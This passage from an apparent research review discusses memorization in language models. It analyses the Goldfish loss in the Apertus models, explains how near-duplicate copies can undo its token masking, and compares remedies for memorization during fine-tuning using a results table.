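With greedy decoding, the models often got stuck repeating the same text, which alone would lower the score. So the researchers also used random sampling, which made the output about as varied as real text. The scores were still 0.175 for the control and 0.180 after 128 exposures.

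After 128 exposures, the 70B model's longest unbroken match with the original averaged only six or seven tokens, compared with five for the control excerpts. The researchers credit the Goldfish loss, but masking 2 percent of tokens can't easily explain a result this low. The first masked token comes after about 50 tokens on average, so if the model had memorized everything except the masked tokens, it should often have recited dozens of tokens before its first error.

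So the model probably memorized little of these excerpts in the first place. One likely reason is that the copies were spread over trillions of tokens, and at least 3 trillion tokens of training followed the last copy. The 70B model's peak learning rate was also a fifteenth of the rate Meta used for Llama 3.1 70B, and the Apertus researchers suspect that it was too low. Without an otherwise identical model trained with the ordinary loss, we can't tell how much the Goldfish loss contributed. Measuring the model's loss on the true continuations could have revealed memorization too weak for recitation.

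### Near-copies reveal the masked tokens

The Apertus models recited 22 of the 10,672 excerpts tested closely enough to score a ROUGE-L of at least 0.7. All 22 came from famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution, which also appeared many times elsewhere in the training data.

The researchers blame small differences between the copies. Changing one token changes the hash for the next *h* positions, so two versions of a passage can have different masks. If the masks are independent, a token stays hidden in both versions with probability 1/*k*², which is 1 in 16 for *k* = 4 and 1 in 2,500 for *k* = 50. A few differently formatted copies would therefore reveal nearly every token, just as new random masks would.

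Line breaks alone can give two copies of a text different masks. The Gutenberg excerpts had about 21.5 tokens per line, so any stretch of 50 tokens contained at least two line breaks. A web page with the same text but different line breaks would have had a different hash at almost every position. With *h* = 13, about 40 percent of tokens would have no line break among the 13 before them, and would keep the same mask in a version without line breaks. Hans and colleagues warned about near-copies and suggested standardizing the text before hashing, which would remove differences in spacing but not in wording.

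The explanation fits the 22 excerpts, but the researchers did not test it experimentally. Very famous passages are also the ones with the most copies, and a model may learn their masked words from quotations and commentary. None of these tests of the Goldfish loss deliberately planted near-copies, even though, as *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* points out, near-copies account for most of the memorized content in large corpora. Researchers could repeat each text in one bucket 64 times exactly and each text in a second bucket 64 times with different line breaks or a few changed words, then train once with the ordinary loss and once with the Goldfish loss. If the explanation is right, the Goldfish loss should reduce memorization much more in the first bucket than in the second.

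### Memorization epoch by epoch in fine-tuning

Heavy repetition is normal in fine-tuning, where companies often train a finished model on a small private dataset for several epochs. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) trained eight models, from Pythia 1.4B to Llama 3 70B, on up to 5,000 samples for up to eight epochs and tracked memorization after each epoch. They counted a sample as memorized if the model reproduced 20 tokens exactly after a prompt of 12, 16 or 20 tokens.

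Memorization rose sharply in the first few epochs, often before validation perplexity reached its best value. Developers commonly stop training when perplexity on held-out text stops improving, but by then the model may already reproduce many of its training samples. Memorization can increase as perplexity improves because a model can learn about a subject in general and memorize particular sentences at the same time.

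Shorter matches gave an earlier warning of memorization. Slack and Al Moubayed counted how many sequences of four to six tokens in the model's output also occurred in the true continuation, in any order. One epoch before the model memorized a sample, that sample usually scored higher on this measure than samples the model never memorized. The researchers then tried stopping training when the average score reached 20 percent. They compared this with using a version of the Goldfish loss and with adding a penalty to the loss when the model gave a short phrase a much higher probability than the original model did.

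| Model | No remedy | Early stopping | Phrase penalty | Goldfish loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 12.2% | 5.5% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 21.8% | 9.8% | 6.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 25.7% | 11.6% | 7.4% | 8.3% |

The table shows the share of samples memorized, averaged over three kinds of task. Both changes to the loss cut memorization by about two-thirds and lowered task performance by around 5 points. Early stopping reduced memorization less and lowered performance more.

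These results do not show how well the hashed version works. Slack and Al Moubayed describe their Goldfish loss as dropping randomly sampled tokens and do not mention a hash. If the mask changed every epoch, the model would have trained on nearly every token within eight epochs, so the reduction must have come from something other than permanently hidden tokens. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) used a hash of 13 tokens when fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B and found the loss effective there too. Combining the loss with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, reduced memorization further.

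Slack and Al Moubayed also measured memorization only on training samples. Running the same test on held-out samples after each epoch would show how much of the early rise comes from the model adapting to the subject.
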